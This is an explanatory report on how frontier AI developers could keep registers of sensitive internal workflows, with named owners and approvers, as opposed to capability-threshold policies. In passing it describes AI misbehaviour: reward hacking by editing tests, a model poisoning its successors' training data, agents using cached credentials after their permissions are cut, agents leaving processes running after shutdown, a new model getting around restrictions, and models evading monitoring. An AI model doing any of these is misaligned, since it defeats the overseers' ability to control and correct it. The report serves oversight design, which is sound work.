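# Internal registers and approval of high-risk AI development workflows

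## What a sensitive AI development workflow is

A workflow register is an internal list that an AI developer keeps of its own sensitive development work. Each entry records the work's purpose, the models and data it uses, what those models may access, who owns the work and who approved it. The owner is the named person responsible for the work and for keeping its entry accurate. The approver is a separate person or body that allows the work to start, change or continue.

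The need for such a register is recent. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now use those models to write research code, run experiments, produce training data and test the models that will replace them. Much of this work happens before any customer sees a result. No frontier developer is known to have published a full register, so public discussion relies on proposals, company policies and partial disclosures about how the work is done.

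Each entry in such a register covers one workflow, which is a repeated piece of development work with its own purpose, models, data and permissions. Permissions are what a person or AI agent in the workflow may access or do, such as reading a model's internal numbers, launching a training job or using the internet.

### How developers build a model

Work on a large language model starts with pre-training. Engineers train a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. The resulting model has learned a great deal from the text but has no consistent way of responding. It may follow a question with three more questions instead of an answer.

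Post-training shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Staff train the network on examples of good answers and then, increasingly, by reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, an automatic scorer grades the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A task, its tools and its scorer make up an RL environment. Scorers are easy to get wrong. If a scorer rewards any program that passes its tests, a model can learn to edit the tests, which researchers call reward hacking. Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints.

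Evaluation is supposed to come next. Testers measure what a checkpoint can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computers, and how it behaves under pressure. Staff then start using the model for work inside the company, a stage that can last months. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release.

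In practice the stages overlap. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. It also quotes Anthropic's remark that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later part of that model's development. A checkpoint can therefore be under development in one workflow while serving as a tool in another.

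### One checkpoint, two workflows

To see how a workflow differs from a model, suppose a developer uses one checkpoint for two purposes.

In one workflow, an engineer opens a chat window and pastes in a training script that keeps crashing. The model returns a suggested fix as text. It cannot open other files or run anything. The suggestion may be wrong, and the engineer may not notice, but a person still makes the change to the company's code.

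In the other, the developer connects the same checkpoint to a program that gives it a goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a command, the program executes it on the company's machines and returns the result, and the cycle repeats, perhaps for hours. This arrangement is an AI agent. The program's account can write to the training code, so the model can open an RL environment, change the scorer, run the tests and submit the change. If the new scorer has a fault and nobody reviews it, the next checkpoint is trained using the faulty scorer.

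The chat assistant and the agent have identical weights but different permissions. Stix and colleagues sort these into access, write and execute permissions, which cover what a system can read, what it can create or alter, and what it can set in motion. The chat assistant has almost none of these and the agent has all three. Stix and colleagues add that, without deliberate limits, an internal system could hold such permissions over its own training and oversight, or over those of its successors. They said in 2025 that no public evidence showed what internal systems could reach.

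A model-level document, such as a published set of test results for the checkpoint, would be the same for the chat assistant and the agent. A workflow can also continue after its model is replaced. A nightly job that sorts through failed training runs might use one checkpoint in May and a stronger one in July, with the same purpose, data and owner. Permissions that were harmless with a weak model may not be harmless with a strong one, so the workflow's record should include the model, and replacing the model should count as a change to the workflow.

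### What sets internal use apart

Kwon and Casper (2026) find in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a company's internal use of AI differs from its customers' use in configuration, access and application.

Configuration is the state of the system itself. Customers get a model with refusal training, content filters and usage limits. Staff often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and they may connect it to private code or let it launch training runs. Access is how people and other programs reach the system. Customers use a metered, logged interface, whereas an employee with the right permissions may rewrite the system's standing instructions, loosen its behavioural guidelines or attach new tools. One AI system may also call on others with little human oversight. Internal applications carry higher stakes than customers' applications. They include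 designing experiments for the next model and analysing detailed behavioural data on users to keep them engaged.

This describes what internal use permits, and Kwon and Casper hedge it with "often" and "in some cases". The claim about weaker safeguards holds for refusals, but a company can monitor its own agents more closely than it monitors customers. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action of the agents on its internal platform before the action runs, though this doesn't show how well the monitor works.

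Kwon and Casper also observe that when a system can call other systems, modify the code they depend on and start training runs, it becomes hard to say where "the system" ends. Workflows have similarly unclear boundaries, which makes it difficult to keep a register of them. If one agent writes training data and another filters it, somebody has to decide whether they form one workflow or two. A careless division could produce two records, neither of which shows that the first agent's output goes to the second.

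Researchers also define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues define it as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization", and Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words. Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively". They define internally deployed models as those that do "privileged tasks" within the developer, meaning tasks that materially shape its AI research, development or operational infrastructure. They list AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generation of training data, model evaluations, alignment and safety research, and upkeep of the core development and deployment infrastructure.

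Their reason is that a model's autonomy inside the company and the controls around it matter whether or not customers can also buy the model. The exclusive definition would stop covering the agent in the invented case on the day its checkpoint went on sale, even though the agent would still have write access to the training code. Charnock and colleagues prefer the term "unreleased models" for models that nobody outside can use. They grant that these pose a distinct problem, because it is especially hard for outsiders to judge what such a model could do if stolen.

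Charnock and colleagues' definition of internal deployment works better for a register. It covers the use of a model inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company also sells the model. But their list of privileged tasks does not obviously cover analysing user behaviour to tune an engagement algorithm, which is one of Kwon and Casper's examples of a high-stakes use.

### Which workflows count as sensitive

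There is no agreed list of sensitive workflows. The privileged tasks come closest, but they include nearly all engineering at a company that builds software with AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its model, wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026. A register that treated every such edit as sensitive would quickly become useless. A workable test is whether a mistake or deliberate sabotage could pass into later models or escape the company's control before a person noticed. Five kinds of work meet this test fairly clearly.

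In autonomous model research, AI agents plan, run or interpret experiments on AI models with little human direction between steps. They have broad permissions and work unobserved for long periods. An agent may need computing power, internal code and internet access at the same time, and each is easy to justify on its own.

Post-training is a sensitive workflow because its scorers and environments determine what the next model learns to do. A badly built environment can teach a checkpoint to reward hack, and other teams may then adopt that checkpoint as a tool.

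Generating training data carries a similar risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model could poison the data used to train its successors. They also cite research in which models passed on behavioural traits through hidden signals in data, which someone reading the data would be unlikely to notice.

Safety evaluation with safeguards removed is responsible work, because testers who want to know the most harm a model could do need a version that will not refuse. During the test, however, the company is running a system that will help with anything, sometimes with access to hacking tools, so the test environment has to keep it contained.

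Changes to training infrastructure affect every model that the infrastructure later produces. Charnock and colleagues list the share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews among the four facts they most want developers to disclose. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude's output grows.

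### How much of the research AI now does

Both Anthropic and OpenAI published figures in September 2026, and the two sets do not measure the same thing.

Anthropic reports that, as of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. "Leads" means AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reports that Anthropic based the measurement on internal work records, including Slack messages. More than 90% of the work was at or above the level where AI collaborates with people, and none was at AL5. The share Claude leads rose from under 1% in February, according to Mint, or from 1% in March, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude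 now leads a quarter of work*.

*Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, counting a workday as eight hours. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's total working time. "Researcher" in these statistics means any member of the research organisation, including managers and infrastructure builders. The data cover most but not all agent use.

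Running time is a poor measure of what the agents finish. OpenAI also claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Yet over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

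An outside check on Anthropic followed in November. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with the company's internal data and staff from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, but called that share very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI still contributed to research mainly as an assistant, and less through fully autonomous work.

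That is in slight tension with the 26%, though both can be true if Claude mostly leads work that doesn't determine how good the next model is. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a similar interpretation in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, saying METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders cannot settle the point because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, on the basis that it could help other developers go faster.

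Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. This may be the most useful number for a register, because nobody can approve that many agents one by one. The agents presumably do far fewer kinds of work, and a named person can be responsible for each kind.

### Other records with similar names

Engineers, security staff and policy researchers all keep or propose lists that sound like a workflow register.

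| Record | Who keeps it | One entry for each | What a reader can find there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government model register | A national authority | Frontier model, or family of models | Who made the model, its size, its test results |
| Model store | Machine learning engineers | Saved version of a model | Where a version came from and where it is in service |
| Account inventory | The security team | Human or machine account | What the account can reach |
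| Workflow register | The developer's governance staff | Repeated piece of development work | Its purpose, owner, approver, models, data and permissions |

The most developed proposal is for a government register. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national databases to which developers would report a frontier model before deploying it publicly. An entry would cover the model's size, the computing power and data used to build it, an outline of its architecture, its security standards, evaluation results and functions. Developers would confirm or update the entry twice a year. A model that a company uses only internally might never appear, because developers would report models only before public deployment. Kwon and Casper note that New York's frontier AI law includes registration of developers but not of their internal systems.

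Engineers usually also call their store of model versions a "model registry", which causes some confusion. This store is a working tool that lets a team retrieve the right file, trace it to the training run that produced it, and roll back when a new version has problems. The account inventory is part of ordinary computer security, and a bank or hospital would have one too.

For the agent that edits training code, the government register might hold nothing until its checkpoint went on sale, and then only a description of the model. The model store would hold the checkpoint, its parent and its test scores. The account inventory would list a machine account with write access to the training code. An investigator with all three records still could not learn why an agent needed that access, whether anyone had agreed to it, or whom to call if the scorer changed overnight.

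A workflow register would hold those facts and point to the entries in the store and the inventory. It is unclear whether developers already have the information needed to build one. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, from building and reconciling an inventory of those models. A workflow register would take more work, because the same model would appear in it many times.

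## The case for a register with named owners and approvers

The argument for a workflow register is that a developer controls its sensitive work better when a named person is responsible for each workflow and a different person must approve it. Without a register, staff who find that a scorer has changed overnight have to search chat messages and code history to find out who was responsible, while the jobs keep running.

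The idea is older than AI agents. Banks keep inventories of their statistical models, and standards bodies have written similar provisions for AI.

### Inventories in banking and in AI standards

Banks use models to estimate, for example, how likely a borrower is to default. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, on managing the risks of these models. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

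The new guidance describes a model inventory as common industry practice. A good inventory covers models under development as well as those in use, with enough information to understand the risk of each model and of all of them together. The regulators also consider it sound practice to name the individuals responsible for each stage of a model's life, and to do extra analysis before using a model beyond its original purpose. They want "effective challenge", critical review by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed.

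Banking is a weaker precedent than it appears. The guidance is not enforceable, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices, and it mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. KPMG, the consultancy, notes that the regulators plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic ones. A bank model also produces an estimate for somebody to use, whereas a research agent runs commands itself. A list of models and their purposes would cover most of what matters about a credit-scoring model but would leave out the agent's permissions.

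NIST, the US standards institute, recommends in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (GOVERN 1.6) that an organisation have a way to inventory its AI systems and fund that work according to its risk priorities. The myctrl.tools page *GOVERN-1.6* explains that such an inventory may hold system documentation, incident response plans, links to source code, and the names and contact details of the people involved.

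ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, covers the same task through the documentation of resources. In a table that matches the framework to the standard's final draft, NIST pairs the inventory provision with controls on documenting data, tools, computing resources and people. Other rows cover intended purpose, roles and suppliers. The framework and the standard together cover most of what a workflow record would contain, but they organise it by AI system, and one checkpoint can serve two workflows with very different risks, as the chat assistant and the coding agent showed. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) also write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that existing AI risk standards, including this one, mainly address narrow AI systems and largely predate frontier models.

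### Duties with no named holder

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched AI developers' published documents for the people responsible for each safety control, and found none named for several important controls.

The researchers had no inside access, so they modelled a generic frontier developer from public material, using the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, system cards, risk reports and the laws that apply to such companies. The modelled company uses AI coding agents that can change its code, and it has reasonable defences, including sandboxes, automated monitoring, human code review and restrictions on access to model weights. The researchers asked how its staff could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm.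 They applied three methods from safety engineering, a field that has long dealt with accidents in which every part works as designed.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) is a way of finding gaps in a plan for running a system. The analyst gives each control a row that sets out who acts, what they do, what they act on and how they learn the result. The generic developer needed 21 rows, and the analysis produced about 50 points on which the public account was incomplete or inconsistent. Developers describe their monitoring, sandboxing and code review in some detail but write much less about who sets the rules. Four control actions had no named executor:

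- keeping the policy on what a model may access up to date;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing the quarterly summaries required by SB 53, California's frontier AI law;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting a model's use when confidence in it drops;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

Access controls and sandboxes enforce policies that have no identified author. Code reviewers examine one change at a time, so it is unclear who would notice that a year of reasonable exceptions had made a policy very loose.

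The study also found that the executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but no named role can withdraw that permission. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* also points out that the public record doesn't name a role that would withdraw the deployment. However, the study's own table gives the officer scaling decisions that can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The gap therefore seems to be narrower, in that nobody has clear authority to withdraw a model already in use, which is largely the same problem as the missing pause power.

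With Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts work out how a command could cause harm if someone gives it wrongly, late or not at all. In one scenario, safety staff shut down an agent only after it has produced something dangerous, because the internal decision procedure was slow or the alert was stuck in a queue. In another, an engineer reduces an agent's permissions, but the agent keeps using a credential cached before the change. The researchers used a language model to help generate about 250 of these scenarios, then checked and condensed them. They warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

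The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with gradual drift, in which permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision is sensible by itself, but the decisions respond to the same pressures and weaken several controls at once, until a problem that one control misses can get past the others too. A change of model can suddenly open a similar gap, because the monitors still fit the old model. The analysis also identified two problems with code review. Agents' work gradually becomes the baseline for judging agents' work, and a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation first tends to confirm it.

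Carlucci and colleagues caution that a duty with no publicly named holder may have one inside the company. They studied descriptions of how work is supposed to happen and did not confirm that the drift occurs anywhere. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately evades its controls. The composite may also overstate what some developers have in place, since it includes a role if even one company describes it. Still, for each workflow, a register can assign two of the duties that have no publicly named holder: maintaining access policy and halting a deployment.

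### The fields of a record

A basic record lists the owner, purpose, model and checkpoint, permissions, datasets and approver. To be usable, it must also show which safeguards are on, which outside suppliers are involved, who may stop the work and when the approval expires.

The **owner** should be one person, with a named deputy. A team name is easier to maintain, but it lets everyone assume that someone else is watching. Carlucci and colleagues include this failure among their scenarios as diffusion of responsibility. If the owner leaves or changes jobs, the approval should lapse until a new owner accepts it, because agents can otherwise keep working for someone who has left.

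A **purpose** stops a workflow from drifting into work nobody agreed to, but only if it is narrow enough to exclude something. For example, "Find cheaper training settings for models below one billion parameters" would exclude an agent that starts rewriting the company's monitoring code, while "Improve research productivity" would cover almost anything.

The **model and checkpoint** field identifies the exact saved version. Engineers often find it convenient to have a job load the newest version, but then the model can change without anyone deciding to change it.

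Most of the danger comes from **permissions**. One of the eight hazards in the STPA analysis is an agent with more permissions than its task requires. The security team can see what an account can reach, but needs to know the workflow's purpose and approved permissions to judge whether that is too much. The permissions field should also include limits, such as how many agents may run, for how long and with how much computing power.

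The **datasets** field records the data a workflow uses and produces. This guards against test questions leaking into training data, and against one workflow's output reaching another untraced. A compromised model could poison its successors' data through such untraced output. The Federal Reserve's guidance covers a similar problem, aggregate risk, which arises when several models depend on each other or on the same data.

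A separate **approver** prevents people from approving their own work, but can still be swayed by a persuasive description of the workflow, perhaps one that an agent drafted. Code reviewers face the same risk when they read an agent's explanation before the code. The approver should therefore look at the permission settings before reading the case for them.

The register should have an entry for each safeguard, with a reason for any that are turned off. This is meant to prevent a model whose refusals were removed for a safety evaluation from staying in service afterwards because it is also useful for other work.

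If the register names each workflow's outside suppliers of computing power, models, data or testing, the developer can find every affected workflow when a supplier reports a fault. A supplier's obligations to the developer depend on their contract and the law.

The field for **who may stop the work** most directly addresses the lack of authority to pause work. It should list people who can each stop the work alone at any hour, and at least one should be someone other than the owner, who may have a deadline to meet. The instructions for stopping also matter. Carlucci and colleagues describe an agent that leaves other processes running after someone shuts it down.

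An **expiry date** works against drift because the permission ends unless somebody makes the effort to renew it, instead of continuing until somebody removes it.

### An entry from discovery to closure

Ideally the owner files a record before the work starts, but a developer building its first register would find many workflows already running. For example, a researcher might write a script to sort failed experiments, and two other teams might start to rely on it without anyone thinking of it as a workflow. Stix and colleagues recommend that a company's oversight board receive regular updates on newly discovered internal uses, especially of systems that stay in service for a long time and keep changing.

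The next step is to rate the risk, which determines how much scrutiny the entry gets. The Federal Reserve's guidance offers a usable pattern, combining a model's inherent risk, which depends on factors such as its complexity and data quality, with how much the bank relies on the output and for what purpose. For an AI workflow, the equivalent would be what the model could do with its permissions and how far the damage could spread before a person noticed. Developers would have to judge this without good statistics. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they identify because doing so would require incident histories and monitoring data that only the companies have. A written rating of high, medium or low, with reasons, is probably the most precise rating anyone can defend.

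The approver can then agree, refuse or set conditions. Urgent work is harder to handle. The Federal Reserve accepts that a bank may need to use a model before validating it, and suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime. A developer could similarly grant temporary approval for a few days. That approval would end by itself, which would also help with the officer who can authorise a deployment before an audit, since no counterpart can withdraw that authorisation. For the riskiest work, a developer could require two approvers, as in the dual-control systems for nuclear weapons that Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from.

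The register becomes a control only when the company connects it to the software that issues credentials. An agent then requests access under a record's identifier, and the software checks that the record is current and grants only the listed permissions. Stix and colleagues recommend authorisation tokens that expire. If tokens last an hour, an agent whose approval has ended can use a cached token for at most another hour.

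A workflow should need a new approval for a different checkpoint, an additional permission or dataset, a disabled safeguard, a new purpose, a new supplier or a large increase in scale. It should not need one for a spelling correction in its record. If every edit needs approval, owners will stop updating the record and it will become inaccurate.

Recertification is a new check before the workflow may continue, either when the approval expires or after an incident. The person doing the check compares the record with what the agents did. A permission that no agent has used for three months can usually be removed. Anthropic uses the same idea of recertification for RL environments.

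When a workflow closes, someone has to stop its remaining processes, cancel its credentials and decide whether other teams may keep using the data and checkpoints it produced. GOVERN 1.7 in NIST's framework covers retiring AI systems safely. The closed record should stay in the register because investigators may need it to trace a fault in a later model.

### Two invented records

The following records are invented, including the people and the numbers. They belong to an imaginary developer and do not describe any company's practice.

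| Field | Invented record A: autonomous model research | Invented record B: post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | R. Lindqvist, training efficiency | T. Adeyemi, coding skills |
| Purpose | Find cheaper training settings for models under one billion parameters | Improve the next product model on programming tasks |
| Model and checkpoint | R-14, as the research agent | P-7, the model in training; R-12, the grader |
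| Permissions | Write to a separate code area; start jobs of up to 12 hours; 200 agents at most; no internet | Save new checkpoints; run RL environments; propose changes to scorers but not apply them |
| Datasets | In: a fixed sample of public text. Out: recommended settings, for record B | In: 1,800 RL environments and settings from record A. Out: checkpoint P-8 |
| Safeguards | Action monitor on; refusals on | Sandbox on; refusals off in the grader, which must read harmful code |
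| Outside suppliers | Cloud company for extra computing power | Vendor of 600 of the RL environments |
| Risk rating | High | High |
| Approver | J. Moreau, internal deployment safety | K. Watanabe, post-training safety |
| Who may stop it | Owner, approver or security engineer on duty | Owner, approver or head of training operations |
| Expiry | 90 days | 30 days |

Each record refers to the other. If record A's agents recommend a setting that makes training cheaper but less stable, someone investigating a strange result in P-8 can see where the setting came from. Without the cross-reference, both records could be accurate and still not show the connection.

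Suppose the developer finishes R-15, a stronger research model, six weeks after Moreau approved record A. R-14 tended to get stuck after a few hours and wait for help. R-15 can keep going for days, and in testing it sometimes found ways around restrictions that had stopped R-14. Lindqvist's team wants to switch to R-15 that afternoon.

If the workflow loads the newest research model automatically, it has already switched models. The purpose, owner and permissions look the same, but the 12-hour limit was harmless partly because R-14 seldom did anything useful in the final hours. The action monitor is also still tuned to R-14's mistakes. Carlucci and colleagues describe this mismatch as a gap between agent capabilities and control calibration. It can arise when staff get a new model before anyone has finished testing it or adapting the monitors.

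If the record specifies R-14, the access software refuses credentials to R-15. Lindqvist requests a change, and Moreau asks for the monitor's results on R-15 and a list of the restrictions R-15 got around. Moreau then approves 20 agents for two weeks, with jobs limited to two hours, while R-14 continues under the original terms. Record B is unaffected because its grader is still R-12. The register also shows which other workflows use R-14, so their owners get a warning before they make the same switch.

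Approving every change takes time. If a developer produces a new checkpoint every week, approvers would soon start approving changes with little scrutiny, or owners would start describing them as minor. Approvers could instead approve a range of checkpoints in advance, provided that each scores below a set limit on agreed tests, and look closely only at a model that exceeds the limit. This arrangement depends on the quality of the tests, which might not measure the ability that matters in a particular workflow.

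### Checking the register against the logs

A register lists only what people have put in it. To find what is missing, a developer can compare it with systems that record activity automatically. The software that schedules computing jobs is a good place to start.

In another invented case, the developer's computers run 400 types of job in one month, and staff can match 340 of them to a current record.

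Coverage by job type = 340 ÷ 400 = 85%

The result seems respectable when every type counts equally, but it changes if types are weighted by computing power, because the 60 types with no record use 40% of it.

Coverage by compute = 100% − 40% = 60%

If the month's total was one million chip-hours, the registered job types averaged about 1,765 chip-hours each and the unregistered ones about 6,667, nearly four times as much. The register covers many small routine jobs but omits some of the largest. If the ten largest unregistered types account for three quarters of the unregistered compute, adding records for just those ten would raise coverage by compute from 60% to 90%, but coverage by job type only to 87.5%.

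Compute is a poor measure of some risks, though, because an agent needs very little of it to change a scorer. The developer should therefore also compare the register with its access logs. If 120 machine accounts can write to the training code and 90 match a record, the register covers 75% of the accounts with that permission, even if the other 30 use hardly any compute. The developer could do the same for accounts that can read model weights or reach the internet.

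A match can also be false, because an agent or a hurried engineer may launch a new job under an old record's identifier. Staff therefore need to check a sample of matched jobs against their recorded purpose. If a tenth of the matched compute was used for something else, the 60% in the example falls to 54%. The logs may also omit local machines or an outside company's computers. According to Carlucci and colleagues, OpenAI reports monitoring about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. In their composite developer, unmonitored traffic comes mainly from bespoke or local setups, which are also the least likely to have a record.

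The comparison can also reveal records with no recent jobs. Such a record may belong to a finished project that still has live credentials, or its work may have moved somewhere the logs don't cover.

### Who approves and who checks

In their report for Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues propose two new bodies to govern internal deployment. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test a model before anyone used it inside the company, set access restrictions and report the results. An Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read that report and decide whether to allow internal use. If it agreed, the board would write a policy on who could use the model and for what. The policy could cover both employees and AI systems as users.

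Stix and colleagues suggest that the board keep working after approval by reviewing patterns of use every day, auditing permissions regularly, especially after near-misses, and requiring records good enough for a later investigation. They prefer independent outside experts to company employees because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. They suggest that government officials could take the seats as models become more dangerous. They admit that an outside board can still fail if others can overrule or disband it, and cite the fate of OpenAI's previous board.

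This proposal fits a register reasonably well, although it covers AI systems rather than workflows. The usage policy already comes close to listing purposes and permitted users. But a board of outside experts could hardly decide on every workflow, and if it tried, it would probably approve long lists it had no time to read. It would be more practical for the board to decide on each new model and set the rules, while named approvers inside the company applied them to workflows. The board could keep the riskiest cases for itself. It would still depend on the Internal Deployment Team for most of its information, and that team would be describing restrictions it had put in place itself.

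Internal audit is one answer to that dependence. An internal audit department checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board of directors. In 2024, Jonas Schuett was among the first to propose one for frontier developers. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) work through the practical choices in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, audits of the technical systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and audits of governance (who has authority to decide and whether they use it properly).

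A register would give auditors something specific to test. They could draw 30 records and check that each owner still works there, that the approval came before the first job and that the agents' credentials match the listed permissions. They could also ask the person named in the stop field to carry out a stop. Gomez and colleagues explain that policies and procedures let an auditor judge whether a control is sensibly designed, but that interviews, incident records and technical logs are needed to see whether it works. They cite the 2017 breach at Equifax, a credit reporting company that had documented risk registers and incident procedures but failed to patch known vulnerabilities, which attackers then exploited. An AI developer could similarly have an excellent register and still fail to fix known problems.

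Timing is also awkward, because companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, and record B would expire and come up for renewal about twelve times in that period. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits for the areas that change fastest, rapid reviews lasting six to eight weeks after unexpected events, and automated checks where possible. The comparison with compute and access logs is well suited to automation. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. They recommend a cooling-off period for auditors recruited from the company's safety team, who could otherwise be checking controls they had recently designed.

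The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already creates some pressure in this direction. Developers that have signed it must assign responsibility for assessing whether they manage systemic risk adequately, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them decide how to do this. It does not require a workflow register, but an assessor probably could not cover internal uses of AI without some list of them.

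### One record for many agents

The obvious objection is scale. No approver could read a request from each of the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's main internal platform, and many agents would finish before an approver reached their requests. Human review of agents' actions has similar limits. Carlucci and colleagues describe a monitoring system at Anthropic in which people reviewed roughly thirty summaries a week as of April.

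A register avoids this by covering classes of work. Record A allows up to 200 agents to do one kind of research under one set of permissions, and nobody approves them individually. If 30,000 agents fell into 300 such classes, the average record would cover 100 of them. With a 90-day expiry, the company would have about 1,200 renewals a year, or 23 a week. That is a substantial workload, but a small group of approvers could handle it. These class numbers are also invented, and a real company might have far more kinds of work.

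The drawback is that the approver never sees the individual agent. One of Lindqvist's 200 agents might receive a badly worded instruction, find a password in an old file and use it. The record would show that this was outside the agent's permissions, but it would take access controls to prevent it and monitoring to detect it. Every agent run should carry its record's identifier so that an investigator can at least trace an incident to the owner. Anthropic has more recently said that an automated monitor checks each action before it runs, which suggests that the company relies on software to control individual actions.

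Grouping workflows into classes can also hide interactions between agents. Two workflows that are safe separately can be dangerous together, for example if one can read confidential code and the other can post to the internet. In some research setups, agents share code and findings by design. An approver who considers one class at a time could miss a route from the first workflow to the second, unless the datasets and permissions fields are precise enough to show it.

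Owners have an incentive to make the classes too big, because a broad purpose and generous permissions let them seek approval less often. An approver who insists on narrow classes will get more records, renewals and complaints about delay, and may give in. No developer has published enough about its own practice to show how narrow the classes can be before people start working around them.

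## The case for governing by model capability and company policy

Frontier developers have instead published company-wide policies about their models. Staff test what a model can do and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Senior people then decide whether the company may keep developing the model, use it internally or release it. Their decision covers the model wherever the company uses it, so nobody has to approve each workflow.

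METR introduced the idea of company policies based on model capability in 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies. Nine of the policies use capability thresholds, eight set conditions for halting a model's development, and nine set conditions for halting its deployment. The dangers they most often cover are help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and automated AI research.

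No developer appears to have argued publicly against workflow registers, so readers have to infer the case for thresholds from developers' policies, under which they nearly always decide model by model. The same companies may keep unpublished internal lists of workflows.

### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles what it defines as the most severe risks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as "the foundation" of its approach when it announced the newer document.

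The newer framework starts with risks of severe harm, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. OpenAI has set three capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none yet for harmful manipulation.

The loss-of-control tiers matter most for development work. A Tier 1 model reliably completes well-defined coding tasks but falls short of human experts. A Tier 2 model is about as useful as an expert on long, complex tasks, and can insert subtle flaws into software without expert reviewers noticing them. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can evade human control in ways that monitoring cannot reliably detect. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

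Before deployment, testers run evaluations with score levels that OpenAI has set in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a new tier. Because a high score does not prove that it has, OpenAI also considers evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model and tests by outsiders before making what it calls a "holistic judgment". It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, and has sometimes counted a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

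OpenAI then decides whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further measures. If it is acceptable, the model may proceed to further development, internal use or release, and OpenAI records its justification, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. The justification draws on recommendations from the company's Safety Advisory Group and, where available, from outside experts.

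Recording those conditions is a good idea, and a workflow register could do the same. A 90-day expiry date ends an approval whether or not anything has changed, but a justification that depends on a model getting stuck after a few hours should lapse as soon as the model stops getting stuck. For that to happen, somebody has to notice the change. OpenAI does list a change in a model's use or its integration into company systems as a possible reason to update the model's report, at least for models under the EU's AI Act.

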